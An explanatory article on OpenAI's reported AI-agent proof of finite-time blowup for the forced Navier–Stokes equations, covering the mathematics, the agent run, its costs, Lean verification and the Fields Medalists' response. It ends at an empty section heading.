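# How OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof led to the Fields Medalists' declaration of September 2026

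## The Navier–Stokes problem and what counts as solving it

On September 8, 2026, OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, published a proof by one of its AI systems that settles the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the motion of fluids that had been open for about 90 years. The announcement, *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), came with a written proof and a version in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step. On September 11, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, published a declaration that AI companies harm mathematics by using its problems as benchmarks. The declaration, which doesn't mention OpenAI or Navier–Stokes by name, was posted on a blog by one of them, Terence Tao, as *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026).

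### The equations

The Navier–Stokes equations apply Newton's second law, force equals mass times acceleration, to a fluid. They go back to the nineteenth-century work of Claude-Louis Navier and George Gabriel Stokes, and engineers and forecasters use them daily, for aircraft as for the weather. In these equations a fluid is a continuous substance, with no molecules in it. The unknowns are the velocity $u(x,t)$, an arrow with three components at each point $x$ and time $t$, and the pressure $p(x,t)$, a single number. For an incompressible fluid, one that keeps its volume however it moves, the equations are

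$$\frac{\partial u}{\partial t} + (u\cdot\nabla)u = -\nabla p + \nu\,\Delta u + f, \qquad \operatorname{div} u = 0,$$

together with a given starting velocity $u(x,0) = u_0(x)$.

The left side is the fluid's acceleration, which has two parts. The term $\partial u/\partial t$ is the rate at which the velocity changes at a fixed point. The term $(u\cdot\nabla)u$ is the rate at which a parcel of fluid changes velocity because the flow carries it to a place where the velocity is different. In a steady river, for example, a parcel of water speeds up when the current carries it into a narrow stretch, although the velocity at each fixed point stays the same. This second term contains $u$ twice, so doubling the velocity quadruples it, and it is the source of most of the mathematical difficulty.

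The right side gives the forces per unit of mass. The pressure term $-\nabla p$ pushes fluid from high pressure toward low. The term $\nu\,\Delta u$ is viscosity, or internal friction. The Laplacian $\Delta$ compares the velocity at a point with the average just around it, so the term slows fluid that is moving faster than its surroundings and speeds up fluid that is moving slower. The constant $\nu$ is larger for honey than for water. The term $f$ is any external force, such as gravity or the push of a propeller. The condition $\operatorname{div} u = 0$ means that as much fluid enters any small region as leaves it.

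Setting $\nu$ to zero removes the friction term and leaves the Euler equations. Researchers often work on the two systems in parallel, but a result for one does not automatically carry over to the other, because even a tiny amount of friction greatly changes how a fluid behaves.

### Smoothness, energy and blowup

The official description of the prize problem is Fefferman's *Existence and Smoothness of the Navier–Stokes Equation*, which Charles Fefferman of Princeton University wrote in 2000 and which the prize's sponsor posted in its present copy in 2022. Fefferman accepts a solution as physically reasonable on two conditions. The velocity and pressure must be smooth, meaning that one can differentiate them any number of times, at every point and at every time from zero onward. And the energy must stay finite: there has to be a constant $C$ with

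$$\int |u(x,t)|^2\,dx < C \quad \text{for all } t \ge 0.$$

The starting velocity and the force must also be smooth. In unbounded space, both must decay faster than any inverse power of distance, and the force must decay in the same way with time. These conditions rule out problems arising at infinity.

From any smooth starting flow, the Navier–Stokes equations have a smooth solution for at least a short time. If the solution stays smooth only up to some finite time, called the blowup time, then the speed somewhere in the fluid grows without bound as that time approaches. Mathematicians call this a blowup or a singularity. No real fluid moves infinitely fast, so the equations stop being a good model of the fluid at a blowup.

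A rough estimate shows why viscosity makes a blowup hard to produce but might not prevent one. In a swirl of width $\ell$ turning at speed $U$, transport changes the velocity at a rate of about $U^2/\ell$, and friction at a rate of about $\nu U/\ell^2$. The ratio of these rates is $U\ell/\nu$. If the swirl shrinks without speeding up, this ratio falls toward zero, friction dominates, and the swirl dies away. To survive, its speed must grow at least about as fast as $1/\ell$. Its energy is roughly $U^2\ell^3$. At the minimum speed, $U \approx \nu/\ell$, this is $\nu^2\ell$, which shrinks with the swirl, so finite energy does not rule out an ever smaller and faster swirl. In two dimensions the energy is about $U^2\ell^2$, which stays near $\nu^2$ at that speed instead of shrinking. Olga Ladyzhenskaya proved that two-dimensional solutions stay smooth, but Fefferman warned that her result gives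 no hint about three dimensions.

The Euler equations have no friction term, so the first half of the estimate drops out and blowup looks easier. Many computer simulations of these equations appear to show blowup, but the calculations are so unstable that Fefferman thought it very hard to draw conclusions from them. Diego Córdoba, a mathematician in Madrid whose work both AI-assisted teams of September 2026 relied on, said in Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* that ten years earlier many people believed in a singularity for Euler, but nobody believed in one for Navier–Stokes.

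### From Leray to the prize list

Modern work on the question began in 1934, when Jean Leray proved that the Navier–Stokes equations always have solutions in a generalized sense. To define these solutions, one multiplies the equations by a smooth test function that vanishes outside a bounded region, integrates over space and time, and uses integration by parts to move the derivatives from the velocity onto the test function. The resulting formula makes sense even for a velocity field too rough to differentiate. A field that satisfies it for every test function is called a weak solution.

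For many equations, mathematicians prove smoothness by constructing a weak solution and then showing that all weak solutions are smooth. For Navier–Stokes, they completed only the first step. The best partial result in Fefferman's account is a 1982 theorem by Luis Caffarelli, Robert Kohn and Louis Nirenberg, which limits the size of the set of singular points. It implies that a singularity cannot trace a path through the fluid over any stretch of time, but it does not rule out a singularity at one point and one instant, the kind that OpenAI's system eventually constructed.

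Weak solutions can also behave absurdly. The standard examples are weak solutions of the Euler equations, found by Vladimir Scheffer and later Alexander Shnirelman, in which a fluid at rest starts to move with no outside force and then comes to rest again. Smoothness rules out such behavior, which is part of the reason the prize problem is about smooth solutions.

In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute, a private foundation, presented seven Millennium Prize Problems, including Navier–Stokes, at a meeting in Paris and offered a million dollars for each. Before September 2026 mathematicians had settled only one of the seven, the Poincaré conjecture. The institute's *Navier-Stokes Announcement* (2026), published on the same day as the declaration, says the list was made to show the public that the frontier of mathematics is open, to stress the value of working on the hardest problems, and to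 recognize historic achievements. It adds that the problems push people to develop new structures and methods and are not "arbitrary puzzles". Fefferman ends his description of the Navier–Stokes problem by remarking that standard methods look inadequate and that a solution would probably need deep new ideas.

The institute's hopes for the problem were thus wider than the criterion for solving it, which is a proof of one definite statement.

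### The four statements

Fefferman gave four statements, A to D, and a proof of any one of them settles the problem. All four concern three dimensions and a positive viscosity.

| Statement | Space | External force | Claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | All of three-dimensional space | None | Every smooth start leads to a solution that stays smooth, with finite energy, for all time |
| B | A periodic box | None | Every smooth periodic start leads to a solution that stays smooth for all time |
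| C | All of three-dimensional space | Any smooth force, zero included | For at least one start and force, no smooth, finite-energy solution exists for all time |
| D | A periodic box | Any smooth force, zero included | For at least one periodic start and force, no smooth periodic solution exists for all time |

In the periodic box, the flow repeats at regular intervals in every direction. Neither setting has walls, so if a blowup occurs, "it's the fluid doing the crazy stuff," as Fefferman told Quanta Magazine. By contrast, Thomas Hou and Guo Luo found a blowup of the Euler equations inside a cylinder in 2013, and a skeptic can attribute that singularity to the fluid's contact with its container.

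A and C could both be true, as could B and D. Refuting A requires a fluid that breaks down with no force, and any such example would also prove C, since C allows a force of zero. But a breakdown that depends on a force would prove C and leave A open.

OpenAI's proof addresses statement C. Constantin, Ignatova and Vicol (2026) restate its main theorem in *Regularity of asymptotically axisymmetric solutions to the 3D Navier-Stokes equations*. For every viscosity $\nu > 0$, there is a smooth force, zero outside a bounded region of space and time, and a fluid that starts at rest and moves smoothly under this force for $0 \le t < 1$. The fluid's energy stays bounded and its motion stays within a fixed bounded region, but its maximum speed grows without limit as $t$ approaches 1.

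Statement C follows quickly from this. Suppose another solution with the same initial data and force stayed smooth, with finite energy, for all time. Two smooth, finite-energy solutions with the same data must agree for as long as both exist, so this one would match the singular solution at every moment before $t = 1$. But a function that is smooth through $t = 1$ stays bounded on any bounded region around that time, and the singular solution does not. So no such solution can exist, which is statement C. OpenAI says the result also covers statement D.

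Fefferman's conditions allow an external force, but it must remain smooth through the moment of blowup and afterwards. Without that requirement, anyone could write down a velocity field that becomes infinite, put it into the equations, and call whatever is left over the force. Normally the leftover becomes infinite too, so the example would show only that an infinite force can produce an infinite speed. To meet Fefferman's conditions, the acceleration, pressure and friction terms must grow enormous and still cancel so exactly that what remains is smooth.

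Smoothness is a weaker condition than analyticity. A smooth force can be zero in one region and nonzero in the next. An analytic function, which agrees with a power series near every point, must be zero everywhere if it is zero on any small region. The force in OpenAI's proof is smooth but not analytic, as Constantin and colleagues point out, and Fefferman required only smoothness.

Specialists disagree about how much a forced breakdown matters. In Howlett's *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?* (2026), Luis Silvestre of the University of Chicago accepts that the Clay problem is settled but holds that the most important question, the one without a force, is not. Córdoba replies that every fluid we know of is under some external force, so it makes complete sense to include one. That is true of gravity, but the critics object to a force designed with great precision to bring about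 one singularity. Their complaint is really with the wording of the problem, which had stood for 26 years, and the problem as worded is solved.

### What a Lean check guarantees

A proof in Lean consists of definitions, a theorem and a chain of inferences, all written in a formal notation. A small program at the core of Lean accepts the proof only if every inference follows from fixed rules and axioms, so any gap makes the check fail. Ordinary refereeing depends on a few experts, who may miss a gap in a long argument. Readers also don't have to trust OpenAI's account of the result, because the company put the files in a public repository and, as The Next Web noted in *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof*, anyone can run the check again.

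People still have to check the theorem statement itself. Lean verifies that a formal statement follows from the axioms, but not that it means what its writer intended. For Navier–Stokes, someone has to compare the formal statement with Fefferman's and confirm that "smooth" covers all derivatives, that the viscosity is positive, that the energy condition is the right one, and that the force meets the official requirements. If the formal statement had left out the smoothness of the force, the theorem would have been nearly worthless, for the reason given above, and Lean would still have accepted its proof. Readers also have to check that the files contain no extra axiom that assumes the hard part.

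Checking the statement and its definitions is far less work than checking the proof, because they make up only a small part of the whole. Once that is done, little reason remains to doubt that the proof is correct. But a Lean check can succeed without anyone having learned why the theorem is true.

### The Fields Medal

The International Mathematical Union, the worldwide federation of mathematical societies, awards the Fields Medal at a congress held every four years. It goes to at most four mathematicians under 40 each time, for work they have done and for the promise of more. Howlett's *25 winners of math's 'Nobel Prize' decry the AI invasion* (2026) makes the customary comparison to the Nobel Prize, which is not awarded in mathematics.

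The winners' authority comes from other mathematicians' judgment that they have done some of the best work of their generation. This makes them hard to dismiss on what good mathematics is. The medal gives them no special knowledge of how AI companies make decisions. It also confers no office, and the winners speak for no institution. The 25 winners received their medals over nearly half a century, from Pierre Deligne (1978) to Yu Deng (2026), and include all four medalists from 2010 and all four from 2022.

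Deng had received the medal in Philadelphia on July 23, seven weeks before the declaration, for work in partial differential equations, the field that includes the Navier–Stokes problem. Plus Magazine (2026) lists the year's other three winners as John Pardon, Jacob Tsimerman and Hong Wang, none of whom was among the first signatories. Deligne wrote the chapter on the Hodge conjecture in the Clay Mathematics Institute's *The Millennium Prize Problems*, the book of official descriptions that also contains Fefferman's text.

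## How OpenAI's agents found the proof in 88 hours

OpenAI began training the model that solved the Navier–Stokes problem on August 28, 2026. OpenAI described it only as an internal model, significantly more capable than GPT-6 Astra, which customers could already use. The agents' 88-hour run started four days later, and the model's training continued through the announcement. Four days is very little time to build such a model from nothing, so August 28 was probably the start of a late stage of training. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says it has cracked one of math's 'Millennium Problems'* (2026), AI companies have for about two years improved their models with reinforcement learning, in which a model works through thousands of problems and gets feedback on which methods lead to right answers. Mathematics suits this technique because its answers are clearly right or wrong.

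Most of what is known about the run comes from OpenAI. Anyone can repeat the Lean check of the theorem, but outsiders have no similar way to check how long the run took, how many agents it used or what the researchers contributed. OpenAI's account is fairly detailed, though, and it resolves most of the contradictions in the press coverage.

### The launch

On Tuesday, September 1, OpenAI's researchers set the new model to work on all six open Millennium problems, a few other prominent problems, and a set they considered easier. They were spurred by the model's results and by a rumor that two Millennium problems had been solved. The model ran as a large number of agents, which are running copies of the model that can work on a task with tools and exchange messages with each other. These agents could run code and read a stored version of the internet, but not the live network. OpenAI says that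 it monitored and isolated them throughout.

The researchers divided the agents into groups of different sizes, and an agent could send messages only within its own group. Separating the groups prevents mistaken ideas from spreading between them, but it also prevents good ideas from spreading unless someone passes them on.

OpenAI gave each problem to several groups in different wordings. For Navier–Stokes, some groups received statements A and B, for smoothness, and others received C and D, for breakdown. A mathematician usually has time in one career to pursue only one side of such a question, but OpenAI could pursue both, so its researchers didn't need to know the answer in advance.

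### From Euler to Navier–Stokes

The agents first succeeded on one of the easier problems, which was whether the Euler equations can break down with no external force. Mathematicians had long wanted an answer to this question too. Nearly 100 agents worked on it together for about 50 hours and found that the equations can break down this way. OpenAI published the result as *Finite Time Blowup for the Euler Equation*, and its researchers admitted they were surprised.

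The Euler solution led the researchers to judge Navier–Stokes the most promising of the Millennium problems. They moved agents to it from the others and put the Euler solution into the agents' prompts. When a further trained version of the model became available during the effort, they switched the agents to it.

They also encouraged the groups to try different approaches. After a while they used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to collect the most useful insights from each group, and wrote follow-up prompts that drew on them. The group that found the proof had received this kind of guidance, and it reached its solution on Saturday, September 5.

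OpenAI has not specified which ideas from the Euler work were used for Navier–Stokes, but the two papers share a tool. Both *Finite Time Blowup for the Euler Equation* and *Finite Time Blowup for Navier–Stokes* cite older work by Lifschitz and Hameiri and by Friedlander and Vishik on how a background flow carries small, rapid oscillations and changes their strength. In the Euler proof, the flow amplifies an oscillation until it is strong enough to amplify the next one, and so on without end. The Navier–Stokes proof uses amplified oscillations to cancel the part of the external force that would otherwise become infinite. The agents may have taken this tool from the Euler solution in their prompts or found it in the literature, which they could also read.

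GPT-6 Astra, the weaker model, then translated the written proof into Lean in another 17 hours, and the check was complete on September 6. The paper is more than 160 pages long, so the model worked at roughly ten pages an hour. Cook (2026), in *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about*, thought this deserved more attention than it got, because producing a machine-checkable proof had until very recently been excruciatingly tedious. It helped that the model started from a finished argument and that Lean rejects a faulty step at once, so the model could keep trying until the step passed.

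### What "88 hours" counts

The 88 hours run from when OpenAI launched the first agents on any of the problems to when its agents found the Navier–Stokes proof. They include the Euler stage but not the model's training or the 17 hours of work in Lean. Getting from the launch to a checked proof took about 105 hours.

If the first agents started on September 1, and the Lean work began as soon as the proof was ready and ended on September 6, these figures put the launch between 3 p.m. and midnight on Tuesday and the discovery of the proof between about 7 a.m. and 4 p.m. on Saturday. The Euler agents needed about 50 hours, so their solution can't have arrived before late Thursday afternoon. That leaves at most about 38 hours for the agents to attack Navier–Stokes with the Euler solution in hand. This timeline roughly agrees with Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough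 amid swirl of controversy*, which reports that Sébastien Bubeck, a mathematician at OpenAI, told reporters the proof was developed over the weekend.

The 88 hours run from the start of a broad campaign to its greatest success. The concentrated part took at most 38 hours, but it would be wrong to use that figure instead, because some groups had worked on Navier–Stokes since the launch and their partial results may have gone into the later prompts.

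Many readers wrongly took the number to mean that 10,000 agents worked on Navier–Stokes for 88 hours. OpenAI (2026) encouraged this misreading when it posted on X, on the day of the announcement, that its system had arrived at the solution "in 88 hours, using around 10,000 coordinating AI agents". Quanta Magazine described the Euler result, then the larger group, and then a proof "after 88 hours", suggesting that the 88 hours began with the larger group. Smithsonian magazine's *A.I. May Have Solved a Longstanding Math Problem With a Million-Dollar Prize* said that around 10,000 agents worked on the equations for the full 88 hours. Semafor's *OpenAI agents find proof to $1 million Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) said that the agents were deployed on August 28, the day the training began. If that were right, the proof would have been ready on September 1, when OpenAI's researchers first heard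 the rumor.

The reported counts of "nearly 100" and 10,000 agents refer to different groups, the first of which solved the Euler problem and the second Navier–Stokes. OpenAI described the second group as "on the order of 10,000 concurrent agents", which is looser than the 10,000 in some reports or the "as many as 10,000" in The New York Times' *OpenAI says it solved Navier-Stokes Millennium Problem in 88 hours*. Since this figure counts only agents running at the same time, the total was higher if the researchers stopped some agents and started others. The announcement gives no total for all the groups on all the problems.

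Elapsed time is also a poor measure of work. If 10,000 agents ran for 38 hours, they put in 380,000 agent-hours, which would take a single agent 43 years of running nonstop. The Euler proof took about 5,000 agent-hours, or seven months for a single agent.

### Messages, tokens and money

OpenAI measured the work in messages between agents and in output tokens. A token is the unit of text a language model produces, on average a little shorter than an English word. The token counts include the agents' reasoning, code and messages. The middle row of the table is the total minus the Navier–Stokes figures.

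| Work on | Messages | Output tokens | Tokens per message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navier–Stokes | 2.7 million | 130 billion | about 48,000 |
| Everything else | 2.2 million | 170 billion | about 77,000 |
| All problems | 4.9 million | 300 billion | about 61,000 |

The agents working on Navier–Stokes produced about 48,000 tokens for every message they sent. The messages were probably far shorter than that, so most of the text must have been work that an agent did on its own before reporting to its group. On average, each of the 10,000 agents produced 13 million tokens and sent 270 messages.

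These averages are not a reliable guide to what a typical agent did. They are calculated as if the same 10,000 agents ran from beginning to end, but the researchers moved agents to Navier–Stokes partway through. The Navier–Stokes totals may also include work by groups other than the one that succeeded, such as those trying to prove statements A and B. The totals don't show how unevenly the useful work was spread. A few agents may have had the decisive ideas while thousands pursued approaches that failed.

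At a generous 2,000 tokens a page, the written proof has about 330,000 tokens, so the agents produced roughly 400,000 tokens for each one in the paper. Mathematicians also discard a lot of work, and much of this text may have helped by ruling things out. But the ratio helps explain why OpenAI needed so many agents to get an answer in days.

More than half of the tokens, 170 billion, went to the other problems. OpenAI did not give a separate figure for Euler, so the tokens for that proof could be in either of the first two rows. The announcement reported no solution to any of the other problems except Euler. Those attempts, as well as the success, are evidence of what the model could do in September.

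OpenAI's executives told reporters that solving the problem had cost "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy*, and Bubeck estimated in Quanta Magazine that the computing had cost several million. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) did a rough check on his blog. At GPT-6 Astra's public price of $50 per million output tokens, 300 billion output tokens would cost $15 million. The Navier–Stokes share would be $6.5 million at that rate.

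The agreement with Bubeck's estimate is reassuring, but some of it may be luck. The price of a token differs from the cost of producing it, and nobody outside OpenAI knows what the internal model costs to run. The count also leaves out the text the agents read, such as papers and one another's messages, which costs money to process. Noam Brown, a research scientist at OpenAI, called the process "very expensive" in The New York Times, but said such costs tend to fall as the company becomes more efficient. Even so, the computing for the proof probably cost more than the million-dollar prize, which OpenAI does not intend to claim.

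### What people contributed

OpenAI's researchers chose the problems, wrote the opening prompts and made sure that some agents worked on each side of the Navier–Stokes question. Their most consequential decision was probably to move agents off the other Millennium problems after the Euler result. This took mathematical as well as managerial judgment, because a result for Euler need not carry over to Navier–Stokes, and the researchers had to guess that this one would help. Thesis advisers make the same sort of guess when they tell a student which problem is ready to be solved, and mathematicians regard a talent for it as a large part of being good at research.

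The researchers also carried ideas between groups. Dan Roberts of OpenAI compared their role to that of "a bumble bee cross-pollinating across different groups", in an interview for the report that The Straits Times carried. They relied on Codex to condense the agents' work, because a person reading one message a minute, without sleep, would need five years to read the 2.7 million messages on Navier–Stokes. What they passed on was therefore largely one model's summary of what copies of another model had produced.

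Smithsonian magazine wrote that the agents "worked largely autonomously", which seems fair for the mathematical argument. By OpenAI's account, the follow-up prompts drew on the agents' own intermediate results, and nothing in it suggests that a person supplied a missing step. But according to the announcement, the researchers directed the work by prompting the agents over several rounds, changing the model and shifting a large amount of resources. An earlier report, Scientific American's *AI may have just solved a million-dollar math problem*, had relayed an allegation that OpenAI finished the job with a single prompt.

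The effect of the steering is harder to judge, because OpenAI reported no run in which the agents had the same computing power but no help after the first prompt. Without that help, they might still have found the proof a few days later or at greater cost, or they might have stayed in their separate groups, each with only part of the idea. The announcement also doesn't include the prompts, so readers can't tell how specific the guidance was. A follow-up prompt could have been as brief as "Try to extend the Euler method" or as long as a page of detailed suggestions.

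The agents could also look up nearly two centuries of published research on fluids, though OpenAI denies that they saw the unpublished results of the mathematicians behind the rumor. *Finite Time Blowup for the Euler Equation* cites Córdoba and his former student Luis Martínez-Zoroa, who had worked out by hand a closely related device in which one layer of swirling fluid amplifies a smaller layer inside it.

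## What the proof establishes

In full, the main theorem of *Finite Time Blowup for Navier–Stokes* is that for every viscosity $\nu > 0$ there exist a bounded region $K$, a force $f$ that is smooth at all times and zero outside a bounded region of space and time, and a velocity $u$ and pressure $p$, both smooth for $0 \le t < 1$ and zero outside $K$, with

$$\frac{\partial u}{\partial t} + (u\cdot\nabla)u - \nu\,\Delta u + \nabla p = f, \qquad \operatorname{div} u = 0, \qquad u(x,0) = 0,$$

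$$\sup_{0\le t<1}\int |u(x,t)|^2\,dx < \infty, \qquad \limsup_{t\to 1}\,\sup_x |u(x,t)| = \infty.$$

The last line gives the finite energy and the unbounded speed. The proof treats only viscosity 1, but multiplying all lengths and speeds by $\sqrt{\nu}$ turns a solution at viscosity 1 into a solution at viscosity $\nu$ with the same blowup time. For example, a fluid 100 times as viscous breaks down in a vortex ten times as wide and ten times as fast.

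This gives statement C, by the short argument above. Statement D, for the periodic box, follows because the pressure is also zero outside $K$. Pressure normally acts through the whole fluid at once, but here copies of the flow can sit in a regular grid, with gaps between them, without affecting one another. Together they form a periodic flow that breaks down. OpenAI's repository of Lean files, *NavierStokesAndEuler*, contains proofs of both statements for every positive viscosity.

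The copy of the paper that OpenAI posted on September 8 is 165 pages long and ends with a list of 16 references. Cook gave the length as 166 pages a day later, and mathematicians have since cited that figure too. OpenAI added references after publication, which probably accounts for the extra page. By Cook's rule of thumb, people would have needed 132,800 hours to put 166 pages into Lean.

### Infinite speed without infinite force

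As noted above, any flow solves the equations if one calls whatever is left over the force:

$$f = \frac{\partial u}{\partial t} + (u\cdot\nabla)u + \nabla p - \nu\,\Delta u.$$

OpenAI's proof defines its force in exactly this way. A small example shows what it takes to keep that force smooth.

If a fluid turns about a vertical axis like a solid wheel, at angular speed $1/(1-t)$, its speed at distance $r$ from the axis is $r/(1-t)$, which becomes infinite at $t = 1$. Friction has no effect, because in solid rotation no parcel of fluid slides past its neighbor. Pressure, which is lowest at the axis, keeps each parcel moving in a circle and cancels the term $(u\cdot\nabla)u$. An external force must supply the remaining term, $\partial u/\partial t$, which equals $r/(1-t)^2$. The speed therefore becomes infinite only because the force driving the fluid does. At $r = 1$ and $t = 0.99$, for example,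 the speed is 100 and the force is 10,000.

If the fluid also flows toward the axis at speed $r/(2(1-t))$ and out along the axis at speed $z/(1-t)$, where $z$ is height, no fluid piles up. Fluid that moves inward turns faster, as skaters do when they pull in their arms. In the direction of rotation, the inflow adds $-r/(1-t)^2$ to the term $(u\cdot\nabla)u$, which cancels $\partial u/\partial t$ exactly. At $r = 1$ and $t = 0.99$, for example, $\partial u/\partial t$ is 10,000 in that direction and the inflow adds −10,000. A suitable pressure balances everything else, so the speed still becomes infinite with zero force everywhere.

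This does not solve the prize problem, because the speed also increases without limit with distance from the axis, so the energy is infinite from the start. Making the energy finite requires surrounding the spinning column with calmer fluid, and the cancellation then fails where the two meet. Much of OpenAI's proof deals with that region.

Finite energy does not rule out unbounded speed in a column, just as it does not in the shrinking swirl described earlier. As an illustration only, take a spinning column whose energy is proportional to speed² × radius² × length. If the fluid moves ten times as fast in a column a tenth as wide and just as long, the energy changes by a factor of $100 \times 1/100 \times 1 = 1$. The energy stays the same however many times this step is repeated.

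### The collapsing vortex

The vortex in OpenAI's proof loses energy as it speeds up, because it gets shorter as well as thinner. The table gives the rates for the vortex's core in terms of the time remaining, $\tau = 1 - t$, and a fixed constant $h$ between 0 and 1/100.

| Property of the core | Proportional to | Change when the time remaining falls 10,000-fold |
|---|---|---|
| Radius | $\tau^{1/2}$ | 100 times smaller |
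| Length | $\tau^{1/2-h}$ | 91 to 100 times smaller |
| Speed around and along the axis | $\tau^{-1/2-h}$ | 100 to 110 times greater |
| Energy | $\tau^{1/2-3h}$ | 76 to 100 times smaller |

OpenAI compared the vortex to spaghetti because it becomes more and more elongated. At these rates, it elongates so slowly that the time remaining must shrink by a factor of more than $10^{100}$ for the ratio of length to radius to grow tenfold.

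The small constant $h$ still matters, because with $h = 0$ the core would keep exactly the same shape as it shrank. Leray considered such blowups in 1934, and Nečas, Růžička and Šverák later ruled out a broad class of them for the unforced equations (Lei and Ren, 2026, *Finite-Time Blowup for Navier-Stokes with Smooth Forcing, Part I*). With $h$ above zero, rotation slowly becomes faster relative to friction, so the fluid makes more and more turns in the time that friction takes to act across the core.

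Inside the core, fluid spirals in toward the axis and then flows out along it, upward above a dividing layer near the middle and downward below it. The inflow brings in angular momentum, friction carries some of it back out, and the balance between the two determines how fast the speed grows. This is the mechanism of the example above, with friction included. Far from the axis, the fluid only circles, more slowly at greater distances, and only friction changes its speed over time. This outer flow solves the equations exactly without any external force.

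The core and the outer flow don't match in the ring-shaped zone between them, the annulus, and the leftover force there grows without bound as $t$ approaches 1. To remove the unbounded part, the proof adds small, rapid waves to the flow, which OpenAI calls pulses. Suppose that a pulse's outward velocity and its velocity in the direction of rotation both vary as $\cos\varphi$ around the ring. Each averages to zero, but their product, $\cos^2\varphi$, averages to one half. Fluid moving outward carries extra rotation and fluid moving inward carries a deficit, so both motions transport angular momentum outward. The pulses therefore exert a net force on the vortex even though their average velocity is zero. OpenAI's system chose them so that this internal force cancels the unbounded part of the leftover force.

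The external force starts each wave with an exponentially small push. The wave then draws energy from the vortex, because the fluid in the annulus turns more slowly the farther it is from the axis, and this difference in speed (the shear) amplifies the wave. The shear also squeezes the wave to an ever shorter radial wavelength. Friction damps short waves more strongly, so it eventually overtakes the amplification and the wave dies away. New waves on finer scales follow as the vortex shrinks.

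The waves can transport momentum only in certain directions, because the transport is proportional to the square of a wave's amplitude, which is never negative. Two families of waves can therefore supply only sums $c_1 v_1 + c_2 v_2$ with $c_1, c_2 \ge 0$, where $v_1$ and $v_2$ are the directions in which the two families carry momentum. The vortex must be shaped so that the missing transport is such a sum. The paper constructs that shape in about 60 pages, in its fourth chapter and appendices.

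Even then, the cancellation is only approximate, so the proof repeats a cycle of corrections, each of which reduces the largest remaining errors and creates smaller ones. Each cycle improves the bound on the remaining error by a factor of about $\tau^{h/10}$. Since $h$ is below 1/100, it takes more than 1,000 cycles to gain a single power of $\tau$, and smoothness requires every power. But the cycle can be repeated forever, and the proof adds up all the corrections. The resulting force and all its derivatives are zero at the point and moment where the speed becomes infinite.

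### Cylinders and cascades

Before 2026, most specialists looked for blowups with computers. Hou and Luo's 2013 cylinder result was a simulation in which the top and bottom halves of the fluid spin in opposite directions and the blowup appears at the wall. *Finite Time Blowup for the Euler Equation* attributes the proof of this blowup to Jiajie Chen and Hou, whose papers from 2022 on combined analysis with rigorous bounds on the numerical errors. Quanta Magazine instead credits the proof to Hou and Luo.

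In this line of work, a simulation or a neural network first finds an approximate blowup, and mathematicians then prove that a true one exists close by. Tao (2026) called this the "mainstream" approach in a September 8 post about a new candidate by Ganeshram, Duruisseaux and Anandkumar for the Euler equations without walls or force. The candidate looked stable in computation, but the proof of stability was missing and might still take an enormous effort.

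Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa worked without computers. The method Martínez-Zoroa introduced in his 2021 dissertation starts from a smooth flow and adds a thin layer of waves, which the flow amplifies. That layer then amplifies a thinner one, and so on, in what he calls an "infinite cascade". Each layer is smooth, and the singularity appears only when infinitely many layers accumulate at one time.

The weak point of this method is the force. Each layer adds a small, smooth leftover to it, but derivatives magnify fine detail. Suppose the layers have widths 1/10, 1/100, 1/1,000 and so on, and each leftover is as large as the square of its layer's width. The leftovers then have a finite sum. Each derivative divides a leftover by its layer's width, so the sum is still finite after one derivative, but after two every layer contributes about 1 and the sum diverges. The total force therefore has a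 first derivative but no second, however smooth each piece is.

The force in the pair's 2023 theorem for the Euler equations is about this smooth. Its first derivative is continuous but too rough to differentiate again. To get a smooth force, the leftovers must shrink faster than every power of the width. Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa came close in 2024 for a simpler equation, which describes fluid seeping through a porous material. They corrected the finer layers more times than the coarser ones, which kept every derivative in space bounded. In *Extending the Córdoba-Martínez-Zoroa IPM Blow-Up to Uniformly Space-Time Smooth Forcing*, Alpöge, Buckmaster and Coiculescu (2026) used the AI models Claude and Codex to make the force smooth in time too. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, then did the same for Euler.

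Friction is also a problem for a cascade, whose waves get ever shorter. Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa, working with Fan Zheng, got as far as a version of Navier–Stokes with artificially weakened friction.

OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof takes less of its mechanism from this program than the press coverage suggests. According to Quanta Magazine, both AI-assisted teams relied heavily on the program, and Fefferman called Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa the heroes of the story. They did show that a force offered a way to approach the problem, and the first posted copy of OpenAI's paper cites neither of them. But in their construction, layers amplify one another and together make up the singularity, whereas in OpenAI's the singularity is the collapsing core, and the waves around it repair its momentum balance. Lei and Ren (2026) draw the same contrast in *Finite-Time Blowup for Navier-Stokes with Smooth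 Forcing, Part II*.

### The Euler theorem

The cascade is much closer to OpenAI's other theorem. That theorem states that there is a smooth starting flow, zero outside a bounded region, that develops a singularity in finite time under the Euler equations with no force. The velocity gradient, the rate at which the velocity changes from place to place, becomes infinite.

Each layer in the 57-page proof can have a large gradient and almost no speed. For example, the wave $\frac{1}{k}\sin kx$ has height $1/k$ and maximum slope 1, however large $k$ is. Without an external force, the construction can't introduce a new layer partway through or leave a remainder. The starting flow must therefore contain the seeds of all the layers, and they must be so small that infinitely many of them still add up to something smooth. To avoid a remainder, the proof corrects the approximate layer at each stage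 until it solves the equations exactly.

According to Scientific American, Bubeck said that OpenAI's model solved Euler by totally different means from Buckmaster and Alpöge's, but solved Navier–Stokes by a method similar to theirs. The published proofs suggest nearly the reverse. Both Euler proofs amplify successively finer layers, though OpenAI's uses no force, which is a substantial advance. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof shares little with Buckmaster and Alpöge's work beyond the smooth force.

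Other mathematicians have already used the Euler method. Zheng's *Finite-time blowup of the IPM equation from smooth initial data without forcing* (October 2026) removed the force from the porous-material result. It follows OpenAI's Euler proof in placing the seeds in the starting flow and correcting each layer to an exact solution.

### What specialists have found

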